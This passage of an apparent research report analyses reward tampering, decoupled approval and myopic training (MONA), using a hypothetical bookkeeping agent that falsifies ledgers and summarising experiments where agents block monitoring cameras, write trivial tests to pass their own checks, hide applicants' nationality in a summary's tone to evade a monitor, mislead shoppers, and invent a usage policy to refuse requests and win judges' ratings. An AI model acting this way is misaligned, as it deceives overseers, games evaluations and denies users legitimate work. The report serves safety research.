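|---|---|---|
| the records | false entries suggest that past alterations saved money | the deliberators rate altering at 3 instead of 0 |
| the people the simulation is modelled on | a year of the agent's reports has convinced the company's accountants that tidy books matter more than accurate ones | the simulated accountants start out with that view |
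| the computers | a full disk stops each deliberation after a day instead of a year | the deliberators judge in haste |
| the options still open | the agent threw away the original invoices | nobody can match invoices any more, so working is worth less |

A model of the deliberators stored before training begins won't reflect any influence the agent has on the accountants, but it will also lack any later tax law. Rerunning a deliberation on another machine deals with a faulty computer. Records are harder to protect. A dated hash of each page shows whether the page has changed since that date, but not whether the agent wrote a false entry in the first place.

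Lost options are a different problem because the snapshot describes them correctly. Once the invoices are gone, the best option may be to rebuild the missing entries from bank statements, which means altering the ledger. Deliberators who approve this are not mistaken, and better records would not change their verdict.

### Corruption or part of the state

Proposition 7 covers some lasting changes, because the corruption C(S') can depend on anything in the new state, including damage done months earlier. If an earlier action made the reporting channel add 10 to every later report, each query receives the same extra 10, so the average update does not change.

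False entries in the ledger change what the deliberators conclude. Suppose they now rate altering at 3 and working at 1, as the misled auditors did. A designer can classify this change in two ways.

- **As corruption.** The true verdict is then the one the deliberators would have reached if the agent had left the ledger alone: 1 for working and 0 for altering. The corruption is 0 for working and 3 for altering. The proof requires it to be equal, so the proof does not apply.
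- **As part of the state.** The deliberators rate each action in the world as it now is, and they have an accurate copy of the ledger. The true verdicts are then 1 for working and 3 for altering, with no corruption. The proof applies, but it guarantees only that the average update follows these verdicts, towards altering.

Uesato and colleagues' definitions fit the second reading better, since δ takes the current state as its input. The first reading also requires the designer to say what the world would be like if the agent had not interfered. That is easy when the agent has forged one figure, and much harder after a year in which its work has affected suppliers, staff and prices. Training uses the same reports under both readings.

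The threshold for uneven corruption also doesn't hold when a change lasts. When each alteration raised the verdict on altering by 3 for just one step, training favoured altering only if the agent altered the records on more than a third of its steps. If false entries stay in the ledger, they raise that verdict at every later step, so one alteration is enough for training to favour altering.

### Why preparing a change does not pay

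Decoupling compares two queries at the same step, so a bonus that raises both reports cancels out. But an agent that sets up such a bonus at an earlier step still gains, because its later reports are higher than they would have been without the bonus. Decoupling doesn't address this incentive, though myopic optimization does.

Suppose a designer dropped the rule γ = 0 and credited each executed action with its own true verdict plus 0.9 times the report at the next step. Suppose also that altering the records at one step adds 10 to every report at the next, and that the next query is about working. Altering then scores 0 + 0.9 × 11 = 9.9, while working scores 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9. Drawing the next query separately does not prevent this, because the bonus is added whichever action the query is about. Altering scores higher for any γ above 0.1, but with γ = 0 it scores 0 and working scores 1.

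Crediting later reports to the query instead of the executed action would not bring back the incentive to tamper, but it would teach the agent nothing. The agent doesn't carry out the query, so later reports don't depend on it and would only add noise.

Uesato and colleagues' experiments in the simulated 3D world fit this division of labour. Their standard agent, which learned from the sum of later rewards, tampered in 78 percent of episodes. Myopic agents without decoupling tampered in 18 percent (policy gradient) and 26 percent (Q-learning), and decoupling lowered these rates to 6 and 12 percent. The myopic agents without decoupling tampered when they had the chance but did not go out of their way to create one. They collected apples as intended until they came across the blocks that carried their feedback, then threw or carried a block to raise the feedback reading and went back to the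 apples.

The standard agent also learned from rewards instead of approval and trained for three times as long, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the horizon. Uesato and colleagues warn that the benefit of myopic optimization probably depends on how much a single action can do.

### Theorem 3.1

Farquhar and colleagues state the point about preparation as a theorem. An agent trained with MONA maximizes rᴵ + rᴬ at each step, where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. Decoupled approval has only the rᴬ term.

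The theorem uses a causal influence diagram, in which arrows run from each variable to the variables it directly affects. One node is the agent's decision, and the utility nodes are the quantities that training maximizes. The agent has a control incentive over X if a path of arrows leads from the decision through X to a utility node. This means, roughly, that the agent could score higher by controlling X.

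Theorem 3.1 concerns the action aᵢ taken at step i of an episode that ends at step T. An ordinary agent has a control incentive over every state and reward from step i to step T, while a MONA agent has one over sᵢ, rᵢᴵ and rᵢᴬ but not over any later state or reward.

1. In the diagram for ordinary training, every reward from step i onwards is a utility node. The path aᵢ → sᵢ → sᵢ₊₁ → … → sⱼ → rⱼ reaches each of them, so the agent has an incentive over everything on the way.
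2. In the diagram for MONA, only rᵢᴵ and rᵢᴬ are utility nodes for this action. The paths aᵢ → sᵢ → rᵢᴵ and aᵢ → sᵢ → rᵢᴬ give the three incentives in the theorem.
3. Later states still depend on aᵢ, but no path through them ends at a utility node for aᵢ.

For the bookkeeping agent, Monday's alteration still changes Tuesday's snapshot and Tuesday's verdict. But training does not count Tuesday's verdict in Monday's favour.

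Everitt and co-authors had already used such diagrams in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. They distinguish tampering with the function that computes the reward from tampering with the information that function receives. In a simulated deliberation, changing the accountants or the computers is the first kind of tampering, and changing the ledger is the second. One of their remedies is to have the agent judge future outcomes by its present reward function, so that it gains nothing by changing that function. However, an agent that takes into account how a changed function would change its own later behaviour has a reason to protect the present one.

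A myopic agent has no incentive to spoil the ledger for later deliberators, but it also has no incentive to maintain or repair it. The deliberators have to create that incentive by rating repairs highly.

The theorem describes what training rewards, and the trained agent may act differently. Farquhar and colleagues note that a model whose developers have given it a "character" might pursue hacks that its reinforcement learning never encouraged. An action that looks good in the short term can also happen to set up a long-term hack. They also show by counterexample that a longer horizon does not always find more reward. An agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 in total, while one that looks two steps ahead takes another path and earns −91.

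### The camera experiment

In Camera Dropbox, the simplest of the test environments, an agent can disable a monitor early in an episode and get more reward later. The agent moves around a four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole in one corner. Its intended task is to push one box into the hole. A camera watches the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent receives 1 point for each box in the hole and loses 0.01 at every step, so it can score higher by first blocking the camera with a box and then pushing both boxes into the hole.

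The approval signal came from a policy that solved the task as intended. Farquhar and colleagues calculated that policy's expected future reward from each situation and added this value to the agent's immediate reward. They then varied how many steps of reward the training optimized. With accurate approval, an agent trained one step at a time did the task properly, while agents trained over many steps learned to block the camera.

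When the researchers added random noise to the approval, the agents needed a longer horizon to do the task reliably. Even with a lot of noise, some horizons gave good performance without hacking. With no approval at all, the agents also needed a longer horizon, but they hacked less than agents with very noisy approval. In a version where the agent needed up to three boxes to block the camera, hacking appeared only at longer horizons. A designer with a real ledger would not know how many steps the shortest hack takes.

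The researchers repeated the basic comparison with neural networks, using ten runs for each method, and found the same contrast. They also began one set of runs with a network that always blocked the camera. MONA removed this habit in about as many steps as it needed to teach the task from scratch. Starting from this habit matters because an agent might otherwise avoid hacking merely by never trying it.

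### An agent that writes its own tests

In the test-writing experiment, the agent produced some of the evidence later used to evaluate it, much as the bookkeeping agent writes the records that later deliberators read. The agent was Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model. Each episode had two steps.

1. The model read a programming problem and wrote ten test cases, each an input with the correct output. A fixed copy of the same model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered.
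2. The model wrote a program, and its score was the share of its own tests that the program passed, minus 0.002 for each character of code.

Ordinary training and MONA used the same scores, but MONA credited the tests only with their own score, while ordinary training also credited them with the program's later score. Farquhar and colleagues told the model to act as a "bad programmer" because it already solved such problems too well for training to show much improvement.

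After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. On a list-sorting problem, it tested only an already sorted list, and its program returned the input unchanged. Leaving out the sorting command saved eight characters, worth 0.016 points. Later it settled on programs that returned a constant. Its measured score rose, but it did badly on held-out tests. The MONA agent had a lower measured score but did better on the held-out tests. This held across ten runs of each method, and both kinds of agent had tried the hack during training.

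The channel that scored the program was intact, since the computer ran the tests correctly and reported the result accurately, as honest deliberators would with a poor file. MONA prevented the hack by giving the agent no reason to write a poor file. It could not have prevented a hack within the second step, such as a program that recognizes each test input and prints the expected answer. A third experiment, on loan applications, showed a similar contrast between the two methods.

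### Follow-up work

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* gives figures for the camera result, taken from the data that Farquhar and colleagues released. Ordinary training ended with hacking in 91.5 percent of episodes and the intended behaviour in 7.7 percent. With MONA, the figures were 0 and 99.9 percent. They confirm the reported contrast but are not a new replication, because they come from the original runs. The reproduction included new runs only of the simpler version that stores its values in a table.

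Its new experiments replace the exact approval signal with predictors trained on examples of behaviour. The best of these agents never hacked, but it did the task as intended only 11.9 percent of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most settings had a single run. An agent that rarely does the task as intended has little opportunity to hack, so the result doesn't show whether a predicted verdict preserves the protection.

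The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists MONA as a remedy for deception by AI agents over several steps. None of these experiments draws a separate query action or uses a long deliberation as the judge.

### Changes that training never rewarded

An agent with no incentive to alter the ledger can still do so by accident. Suppose each step has a 0.001 probability of causing a lasting alteration, perhaps because the agent sometimes overwrites the wrong line while matching invoices. The probability of at least one such alteration by step 1,000 is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63 percent. At one step a minute, the agent reaches step 1,000 in less than 17 hours.

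Training may never lower this rate, because the accident is a side effect of work that the deliberators approve of. They could discourage it only by foreseeing the risk and preferring a more careful way of working. Uesato and colleagues trained one agent on secure rewards, so it had nothing to gain from tampering, but it still disturbed the feedback blocks enough to count as tampering in 6 percent of episodes. At that rate, the chance of at least one such disturbance in 12 episodes is 52 percent. Each episode in their experiment starts afresh, whereas errors in a company's ledger carry over to later steps.

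How much the accidents matter depends on repair. If someone notices and corrects an altered ledger with probability 0.01 per step, then in the long run the ledger is altered for a share f of the time, where

f = 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.01) ≈ 9 percent.

The formula holds because, over a long period, the ledger must leave the altered state as often as it enters it. Without repair, f approaches 100 percent, however rare the accidents are.

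A long deliberation that depends on many records is likely to use an altered one, even if each is altered only 9 percent of the time. If a verdict depends on 20 independent records with this accident rate and repair rate, at least one is altered 85 percent of the time.

The designer could also restore the ledger from a clean copy at fixed times. Restoring it once a day leaves it altered about 47 percent of the time, and restoring it once an hour leaves it altered about 3 percent of the time. This requires a copy known to be clean, which cannot include new entries that nobody has checked.

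### When an altered verdict approves further alteration

Suppose the false entries make the deliberators rate altering at 3 and working at 1, as before. What the agent learns depends on whether it treats a clean ledger and an altered one as different situations.

If the agent cannot tell a clean ledger from an altered one, the same parameters learn from both cases. Working leads altering by 1 when the ledger is clean and trails it by 2 when the ledger is altered. If the ledger is altered in a fraction f of steps, working's average lead is (1 − f) − 2f = 1 − 3f. At f = 9 percent the lead is 0.73, so training still favours working. Training favours altering once f exceeds a third, which would happen if the ledger were restored daily but not if it were restored hourly.

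If the agent can tell a clean ledger from an altered one, it learns to work when the ledger is clean and to alter it further when it is already altered. This habit can prevent repair. Suppose the agent comes to alter the records on 95 percent of steps while the ledger is altered, and a correction lasts only if the agent isn't altering the records at the same moment. The repair rate then falls from 0.01 to 0.0005, and f rises from 9 to 67 percent. The agent doesn't need to plan ahead for this to happen, because training follows the verdict at each step.

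If the agent stored a separate value for each state, the habit would stay in the altered state. But a neural network uses the same parameters in all states, so what the agent learns in one state partly carries over to others. Suppose an update made with an altered ledger affects behaviour with a clean ledger by a fraction κ of its effect on behaviour with an altered one, and the agent is currently equally likely to alter the records in both states. The net push towards working with a clean ledger is then proportional to (1 − f) − 2κf. With κ = 0.5 and f = 67 percent, this is −0.33, so the agent begins to alter clean ledgers too, which raises f further.

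Myopic optimization does not help once this loop has begun, because the agent already gets the higher rating at the step where it acts. The designer has to keep f low, or stop training on verdicts from snapshots that later turn out to be false. The second is possible only if the program has stored the snapshots and the agent's earlier parameters.

### Ngo's objections to myopic training

Richard Ngo, who also worked on decoupled approval, argued in 2020 that myopic training has major drawbacks and no clear safety benefit. Rohin Shah, later the senior researcher on MONA, defended myopic training.

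Ngo said the drawback is that the approver has to foresee every method the agent ought to learn, and so has to be more intelligent than the agent, perhaps much more. AlphaGo's designers needed only a rule that recognizes a won game. Ngo thought that having to understand the merits of each move first would have delayed the program by years or decades. Shah answered that somebody has to predict long-term effects, because nobody can wait a century before rating an action. He preferred to leave the predictions to an overseer that is slower but more capable than the agent, a description that fits a long simulated deliberation.

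Ngo also showed that any approval function M can be turned into an ordinary reward that makes the same behaviour optimal:

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ · maxₐ′ M(s′, a′).

In the ledger example with γ = 0.9, working with a clean ledger earns a reward of 1 − 0.9 × 1 = 0.1. Altering a clean ledger earns 0 − 0.9 × 3 = −2.7, because the formula subtracts in advance the discounted value of the inflated verdict of 3 that the agent will receive next. An ordinary reward, such as the money a company saves, includes no such subtraction. The equivalence therefore doesn't show that ordinary rewards are as safe as approval, and Ngo noted that it fails if the agent can influence the training process.

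He concluded from the formula mainly that myopic training may well produce an agent that makes long-term plans, because estimating the long-term value of an action requires planning, whether the estimate serves as a reward or as approval. Shah agreed, but saw a different benefit in using approval. A small error in a reward function can make a catastrophic plan the best one, while a small error in approval probably won't. He gave the example of a program that learned to drive a racing boat in circles for points, which a person judging each action would not have approved.

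Even an agent that cares only about its own step might act for the sake of other steps. *Open Problems with Myopia* describes an agent with two buttons. One gives it 1 point and ends the environment, and the other takes 1 point from it and gives 10 to the agent in the previous episode. If each agent expects its successor to reason as it does, it expects to gain 10 − 1 = 9 points by pressing the second button. Similarly, a bookkeeping agent might accept a slightly lower rating now to inflate the next one, assuming it did the same for itself a step earlier. Theorem 3.1 does not rule this out, because it covers only what the action causes.

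Ngo doubted that an agent would ever stumble on a way to change its training code. In Ngo's view, an agent would tamper only if it already wanted to, and developers should prevent that desire from arising. This is plausible for well-secured code but less convincing for records, which the agent handles constantly. The test-writing agent, for example, found its hack within about 500 training steps by writing worse tests.

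Ngo's last objection concerns manipulation. Suppose an agent writes a novel and a supervisor rates it one paragraph at a time. To judge the first paragraph, the supervisor predicts the rest of the book. If the agent plans to include pro-AI propaganda, an accurate prediction will include it too, and it may persuade the supervisor before the agent has written it. Ngo argued that a supervisor whose predictions were too rough to reproduce the propaganda would also be unable to judge a complicated but honest plan, such as the design of a rocket.

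A commenter replied that many nearly independent approvals would have to fit together to produce a dangerous policy. Ngo answered that the approvals are not independent, because the supervisor judges every action by the same forecast. Lasting changes strengthen his answer, since one false entry in the ledger can affect every later verdict that relies on it.

They also discussed a compromise in which the approver watches what actually happens before rating each action. Ngo accepted that this would make the approver's task easier but would also leave the approver more open to manipulation.

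## Choosing the evidence the deliberation may use

The deliberators start from a fixed snapshot of records, which cannot contain the result of an action that nobody has carried out. They have to work out what the query action would lead to, and the designer has to decide what evidence they may use. The ledger examples below and the argument that deliberators would run simulations are this report's additions to the published work.

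### Rating something that did not happen

If the bookkeeping agent changed suppliers in January, an auditor in June can look up the deliveries and bills. If changing suppliers was only a query action, those records don't exist, so the deliberators have to predict how the new supplier would perform. They also have to predict what the agent would do next, since a sound plan may be harmful if the agent abandons it halfway. If they predict six months one at a time, and each prediction has a 90 percent chance of being right when the earlier ones were, the chance that all six are right is only 53 percent.

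Deliberators with a year and a powerful computer would probably build a model of the company instead of relying on guesses. They could start it from the snapshot, carry out the query action inside it, let a simulated bookkeeper continue for six months, and read off the result.

The choice of evidence can undo decoupling. Suppose the deliberators take the result from the simulated company's ledger. When the query is to alter the records, that ledger includes the alteration and shows 10 points of savings that do not exist. When the query is to work, it shows 1 point. The verdicts are 10 and 1, as in ordinary approval training, because the query action is also the action executed inside the simulation. The report of these verdicts is uncorrupted, so training pushes the agent towards altering the records. There is no threshold either, because the verdict on altering is 10 even if the real agent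 has never altered anything.

A simulation also has the advantage over the real company that the deliberators can inspect all of it. The program can record every simulated entry and who changed it, so they can compare the ledger with what happened in the simulation. The danger is greatest when they use a single number from the simulation as the verdict.

### The loan experiment

Farquhar and colleagues tested what happens when approval depends on how an episode turns out. Their agent, again Gemini 1.5 Flash, worked in two steps to review invented applications for a $5,000 loan. Each application gave the applicant's age, gender, nationality, income, expenses, education and occupation.

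1. It read the application and summarized the relevant factors without giving a decision. A fixed copy of the same model, the monitor, rated from 0 to 10 how far the summary discussed or hinted at nationality. The agent lost a tenth of that rating.
2. It read only its own summary and answered "accept" or "reject". It received 1 if the answer matched the label in the data and −1 if it did not.

The researchers built a bias into the labels. They marked an application "accept" if income exceeded expenses and "reject" otherwise, then reversed a random 30 percent of the labels. They then made every applicant labelled "accept" Welsh and every applicant labelled "reject" English. The researchers wanted the agent to go by income and expenses, which is fairer but matches only 70 percent of the labels and averages 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. An agent with access to the nationality can average 1.

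Ordinary reinforcement learning produced agents that scored above 0.4, although the monitor's penalty stayed below 0.002. These agents conveyed nationality through the tone of the summary. In one example, a teacher earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. When her application listed her as Welsh, the summary mentioned a "very low debt-to-income ratio". When the researchers changed only her nationality, to English, the summary included a warning that she had very little disposable income. When they swapped the nationality on applications but kept the labels, the ordinary agents' scores fell sharply, so their decisions depended on nationality.

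MONA used the same scores but gave the summary no credit for the later decision. Its agents scored about 0.4, and swapping the nationality made little difference. The monitor does not explain why the ordinary agent behaved differently. In one experiment the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's penalty, so it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the ordinary agent still hid the information in its tone. They think the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before training.

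The researchers then compared two sources of approval for the summary, keeping training myopic in both cases. One was a language model's rating, as before. The other was the score of a loan decision that a frozen model made after reading the summary. The agent behaved as intended when trained on the rating, but when trained on the decision score it quickly learned to encode nationality in the summary's tone again. The frozen model's decisions then came to depend on nationality, even though that model was not trained.

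The scoring rule explains why myopic optimization did not help. A neutral summary can earn at most 0.4 on average, whoever reads it, while a coded summary can earn up to 1. The agent receives the extra 0.6 at the step where it writes the summary, so setting γ = 0 does not remove it. (This comparison uses the best possible scores, not measured ones.)

In a related test, a frozen model was given the ordinary agents' summaries. Early in training, it scored almost as well as the agents themselves, so the code worked on a reader that had never learned it. Later the agents developed a version that they could read much better than the frozen model. Myopic optimization removes the incentive to develop the later version, but agents are still rewarded for using the earlier one whenever the frozen model's results count as approval.

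### How this resembles decoupled approval

Farquhar and colleagues call approval from a frozen policy "conceptually related to decoupled approval". The methods differ considerably, but both prevent the agent from gaining through one part of its own behaviour. Using a frozen policy prevents gains through the agent's later behaviour, because training cannot reward a summary for suiting the agent's own way of reading it. Decoupled approval prevents gains through the action the agent has just carried out, because training cannot reward that action for raising the reported approval.

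| | Approval from a frozen policy | Decoupled approval |
|---|---|---|
| the action that receives the score | starts the episode | comes from a separate draw, and nobody carries it out |
| the actions that follow it | come from the frozen model | exist only in the approver's forecast |
| the score | is the measured result of the episode | is the approver's opinion |
| effects of the scored action on the result | count towards its score | count only as far as the approver foresees and values them |

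The loan result is therefore not a counterexample to Proposition 7. The hidden code earned high approval because the approval measured the wrong thing, not because the code corrupted a report on its way to the learning algorithm. If deliberators rated a query summary by simulating the loan decision and adopting the score, decoupled training would still teach the same code.

### Six ways to build approval

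Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to construct approval, roughly from the safest to the least safe. In general, the more the approval depends on the outcome the agent achieves, the higher the measured reward and the greater the risk.

1. **The overseer's own plan.** The overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves and approves an action if it would help them. This is among the safest methods but limits the agent to plans the overseer could carry out.
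2. **The overseer's estimate of the action.** The overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues, without seeing what the agent does next. Judging a plan is easier than inventing one, so this allows more. The main experiments used it, and the researchers expect it to be the right choice in many cases.
3. **A more powerful predictor.** The overseer asks a prediction market or a research team to make the judgement. The agent can then use plans that only the predictor understands, but the overseer has to make sure that the predictor answers the intended question.
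4. **Simulated outcomes with the overseer acting.** The overseer finishes the task in an accurate simulator, or in the real environment, and uses the resulting reward. The agent can gain by nudging the overseer into completing a hack unawares, as it did with the frozen loan reader.
5. **Simulated outcomes with the agent acting.** The agent finishes the task in a simulator. If the simulator is perfect, the incentives are similar to those of ordinary reinforcement learning. If it isn't, the agent at least has no incentive to exploit features of the real world that the simulator lacks.
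6. **The real outcome.** The overseer watches the whole episode and calculates what ordinary reinforcement learning would have calculated, which removes the benefit of MONA.

Playing out outcomes with a frozen policy is attractive because it comes with a guarantee. Suppose the approval for an action is the expected future reward if an expert policy π takes over afterwards. The paper's Theorem C.4 then states that the trained agent's expected total reward V is at least as high as the expert's in every state s, or V_MONA(s) ≥ V_π(s). This is because the agent chooses the best action available now and could always have chosen the expert's. But V counts measured reward, so in the loan task the guaranteed improvement can come entirely from the hidden code.

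A simulated deliberation could fall almost anywhere on the list, depending on what the designer lets it use.

| What the deliberators use | Closest method on the list |
|---|---|
| the snapshot, and their own plan for finishing the task | the overseer's own plan |
| the snapshot, and a forecast of how the agent would continue | the overseer's estimate of the action |
| a simulated company in which simulated people continue the task | simulated outcomes with the overseer acting |
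| a simulated company in which a copy of the agent continues | simulated outcomes with the agent acting |
| what really happened after the query action | the real outcome, which exists only if both draws gave the same action |

Length alone does not make a deliberation less safe by this standard. Farquhar and colleagues allow prediction markets and tournaments as approvers, as well as "entire research projects". Because training can happen offline, these approvers can take longer than the agent could wait.

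As with a powerful predictor, however, the designer probably cannot follow all of a long deliberation's reasoning. In the researchers' example, traders in a prediction market notice the code in a loan summary and correctly predict a high score. The overseer sees only the high prediction and rewards the code. The same thing could happen if the designer asked simulated deliberators what score an action would get. Asking them whether the company should want the action gives them a reason to report the code.

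Old outcomes can also enter through the snapshot. If it contains last year's figures, and past alterations appear to have saved money, deliberators who rate actions by their record will favour whatever raised the figures before. Training then rewards measured results a year late, even though no deliberator sees what follows the query action. Leaving out the results of the agent's own past actions would prevent this but also hide evidence of past mistakes.

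Nobody has yet tested the whole list. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* leaves simulated outcomes to future work, whether the overseer or the agent acts in the simulation.

### The case for showing simulated outcomes

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that judges should see simulated outcomes before rating an AI system's advice. They worry that a judge who has to predict the result of the advice will rely on the advice itself, so the system can raise its rating by making the judge too optimistic. In their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, a simulated user receives the advice and makes a decision, a world model simulates the result, and the judge rates the advice after seeing that result. The designer can leave the conversation out of the world model's input so that false promises do not improve the simulated result.

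The main test used a shopping assistant. A customer had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and either bought one of three products or bought nothing. Only the assistant could see the specifications. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that missed the requirement scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid.

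Llama-2-7B, a small model, learned to please customers and mislead them when ratings were given right after the conversation. Its average rating was 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its customers' average score was −0.71. With simulated outcomes, the average rating was 0.41 and the average score was 0.18. The average score was still 0.12 when the assistant's own, weaker model simulated the outcomes.

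A study with 200 people gave a similar result for another small model, Llama-3-8B. Participants first rated the two assistants almost equally on a five-point scale, with 3.74 for the one trained on immediate ratings and 3.69 for the one trained on simulated outcomes. After buyers learned whether their product met the requirement, the ratings were 2.65 and 3.71. The regret rates were 64 and 23 percent.

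The effect on flattery in general was much smaller. On a benchmark that measures how far a model's answers shift when the user's stated preferences change, the model scored 68.5 percent before this training, 70.0 percent after training on immediate ratings, and 66.7 percent after training on simulated outcomes.

Liang and colleagues also prove that a longer simulated future gives a better comparison between two ways of behaving. If the simulation covers N steps, the part it leaves out can change the comparison by at most

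γ^(N+1) · (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ),

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards at one step. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, this limit is 3.1 for 10 steps and less than 0.05 for 50 (an added calculation). The limit covers only what the simulation leaves out, not errors in what it includes. The researchers acknowledge that a simple query to a world model may miss complicated chains of cause and effect.

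Farquhar and colleagues reply that flattery is a single-step problem, while hindsight makes multi-step hacks possible, as in the loan experiment. For very capable future systems, they think it is safer to keep outcomes out of the approval and use other methods against flattery.

The two experiments are less opposed than this suggests. In both, a simulated reader acts on the agent's text, and the result affects the agent's score. The shopping score measures whether the customer got what they needed, which the assistant's words cannot change once the customer has chosen. The loan score measures agreement with labels that the researchers had deliberately made unfair. Simulated outcomes helped or did harm depending on whether they were a better or worse guide than the judge's first impression. A real company's figures are probably a better guide in some cases and a worse one in others.

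For the bookkeeping agent, a reasonable compromise would be to let the deliberators use a model without access to the agent's proposal to simulate particular facts, such as whether a supplier would deliver on time. They would then judge the action themselves rather than adopt the simulated profit as their verdict. Nobody has tested this arrangement with a long deliberation.

### Persuasion by the proposal itself

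The deliberators must read the query action to rate it, so the designer cannot exclude it from the evidence. If the action is a text, its wording is part of K, and decoupling does not prevent the true verdict δ(S, K) from depending on that wording.

In Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano discussed an approval-directed agent's incentive to manipulate its judge. The agent has this incentive when the judge sees a proposed action, even if nobody carries the action out. Training will favour proposals that distort the judge's thinking just by being read. He noted that some AI safety researchers consider this a fatal objection.

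Training can find such a proposal by chance. Suppose one in 10,000 wordings of a proposal to alter the records persuades the deliberators to rate it above doing the work. An agent that submits 1,000 different wordings has about a 10 percent chance of finding one. With 100,000, it would find about ten. Each success makes the agent more likely to produce the same wording again, and because executed actions come from the same policy, the agent will eventually carry the proposal out. Long deliberations take a lot of compute, which limits this search, but a predictor of the verdict that needs little compute would remove the limit.

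The designer could let the agent argue for its proposal. Farquhar and colleagues allow this but warn that it makes single-step hacking more likely. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) tested a similar choice by showing language model judges both an answer and the reasoning behind it. Weak judges often accepted wrong answers that came with fluent reasoning. Strong judges used the reasoning as evidence to some extent, but reasoning that only looked good misled them too.

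It is less clear whether a judge that thinks for longer is harder to persuade. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) had 20 model set-ups decide 15 legal cases on which real appeal judges had disagreed. Four models, three of which also served as judges, wrote the arguments for each side. They measured how far each advocate's success rate departed from 50 percent, since a judge that decided only on the merits would favour no advocate. The average departure ranged from 8 to 20 percentage points.

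More reasoning reduced this figure in five of six comparisons among large commercial models. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it fell from 12.8 to 10.3 points in one version of the test. Among small commercial models it mostly rose, going from 14.5 to 20.1 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The only statistically significant difference was for GPT-5-nano, which was easier to persuade when it reasoned more. With minimal reasoning, that model changed its decision in 58 percent of trials when the researchers reversed the order of the two sides, so its apparent resistance to persuasion was probably closer to guessing.

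Another of Suttle and Lillis's tests is closer to the case of a proposal that nobody argues against. The judge first decided on the facts alone, then read one argument against its decision. It reversed 7 to 19 percent of its decisions in the six set-ups with large commercial models and 29 to 93 percent in the others. More thinking lowered the reversal rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 18 to 11 percent but raised it for Qwen3-32B, an open model, from 81 to 93 percent. The choice of model mattered much more than the amount of thinking. Suttle and Lillis also cite 2025 experiments by Zhao and colleagues, who found reasoning models less easily persuaded.

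These tests used arguments that nobody had trained against the judge. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used judges to train other models, which is much closer to decoupled approval. They trained small judges to imitate a stronger one, then trained models on the small judges' scores and had the stronger judge evaluate the results. Models trained on judges that scored without reasoning soon did well with those judges but badly with the stronger one. When the small judges reasoned first, the models did well with both, and longer reasoning improved the results further.

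However, the models reached those high scores by deceiving the stronger judge too. They refused the user's request, invented a usage policy that forbade it, and added an assessment that praised the refusal. One small model trained this way won about 90 percent of creative writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. The judges' instructions already included a rule against outputs designed to win high scores.

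This is the most worrying result for a deliberating judge, because reasoning stopped the cruder hacks but training then produced a trick that also worked on better judges. The small judges could write at most 4,096 tokens, so the experiment is weak evidence about months of thought. But it suggests that a designer should not take a high rating from a second, stronger judge as proof that the first judge was right.

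The designer can make persuasion harder by having a separate model restate each proposal in plain language and by assigning some deliberators to argue against it. The restatement removes tricks of style but not false claims. Opponents can expose those, though the legal experiment suggests that the better advocate will still have an advantage.

### How long the deliberation has to be

The deliberators need enough time to check a proposal's claims, but they do not need to settle every question about what is good. Christiano argued in the same Arbital essay that to rate an action well enough, the judge needs to know everything the AI system knows, "and nothing more". But judging a whole future might require people to become much wiser and to work out what kind of society they want.

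His example is an AI choosing between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Suppose the AI's evidence gives box A a 70 percent chance. Judges with the same evidence and at least as much time to think will prefer A. Judges who went on to discover where the diamond really is might prefer B, but the AI cannot know that in advance, and its best prediction is still that they will prefer A. Formally, if X is the value of an action and the judges have all the AI's evidence and more,

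E[ E[X | judges' evidence] | AI's evidence ] = E[X | AI's evidence].

The AI's forecast of a better-informed rating equals its own estimate, so the extra knowledge does not change its choice.

An agent trained by decoupled approval learns from actual verdicts instead of predicting them, so the judges' extra knowledge affects it. Suppose judges with only the agent's evidence always rate box A at 0.7 and box B at 0.3, a difference of 0.4. Judges who know where the diamond is rate the right box at 1 and the other at 0. Their average difference is still 0.4, but any single comparison gives 1 or −1. Estimating the difference with a standard error of 0.2 then takes 21 pairs of verdicts, whereas one pair from the less-informed judges gives it exactly. (These numbers are an added calculation.) Extra knowledge is worth the additional verdicts if it applies to later cases, as a new accounting rule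 would, but knowledge about one box on one day only rewards lucky guesses.

Judges who know less than the agent are a more serious problem. If the agent has noticed that A is heavier but the judges have not, the judges may rate both boxes at 0.5, and then training gives the agent no reason to use what it knows. If the agent can also make false claims about the boxes that the judges cannot check, training may reward it for making them.

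Simulated deliberators could take a long time to match the agent's knowledge. An agent that answers in a second may have learned from 200,000 invoices. A person who read one a minute for eight hours a day would need 417 working days to read them all. The deliberators could search the invoices by computer, or they could question a copy of the agent about them, but then they would have to check whether the copy's answers were true.

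Developers can only train an agent on the results of a reflection that someone has carried out, so Christiano expected something like a week of work by people with AI assistants. He left open whether that would inform them well enough. The required time grows with the agent's abilities, so a deliberation that was long enough at the start of training may be too short by the end.

Some gaps in the judges' knowledge are harmless. The monitor in the loan experiment did not detect the hidden code, but it also did not rate proposals higher for using it, so the MONA agent gained nothing by using it. A gap becomes dangerous when it lets a bad proposal earn a higher rating than a good one. The deliberation therefore has to be long enough to check the reasons a proposal gives for approval and to check for omitted facts that would change the verdict.

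## Testing whether tampering is still rewarded

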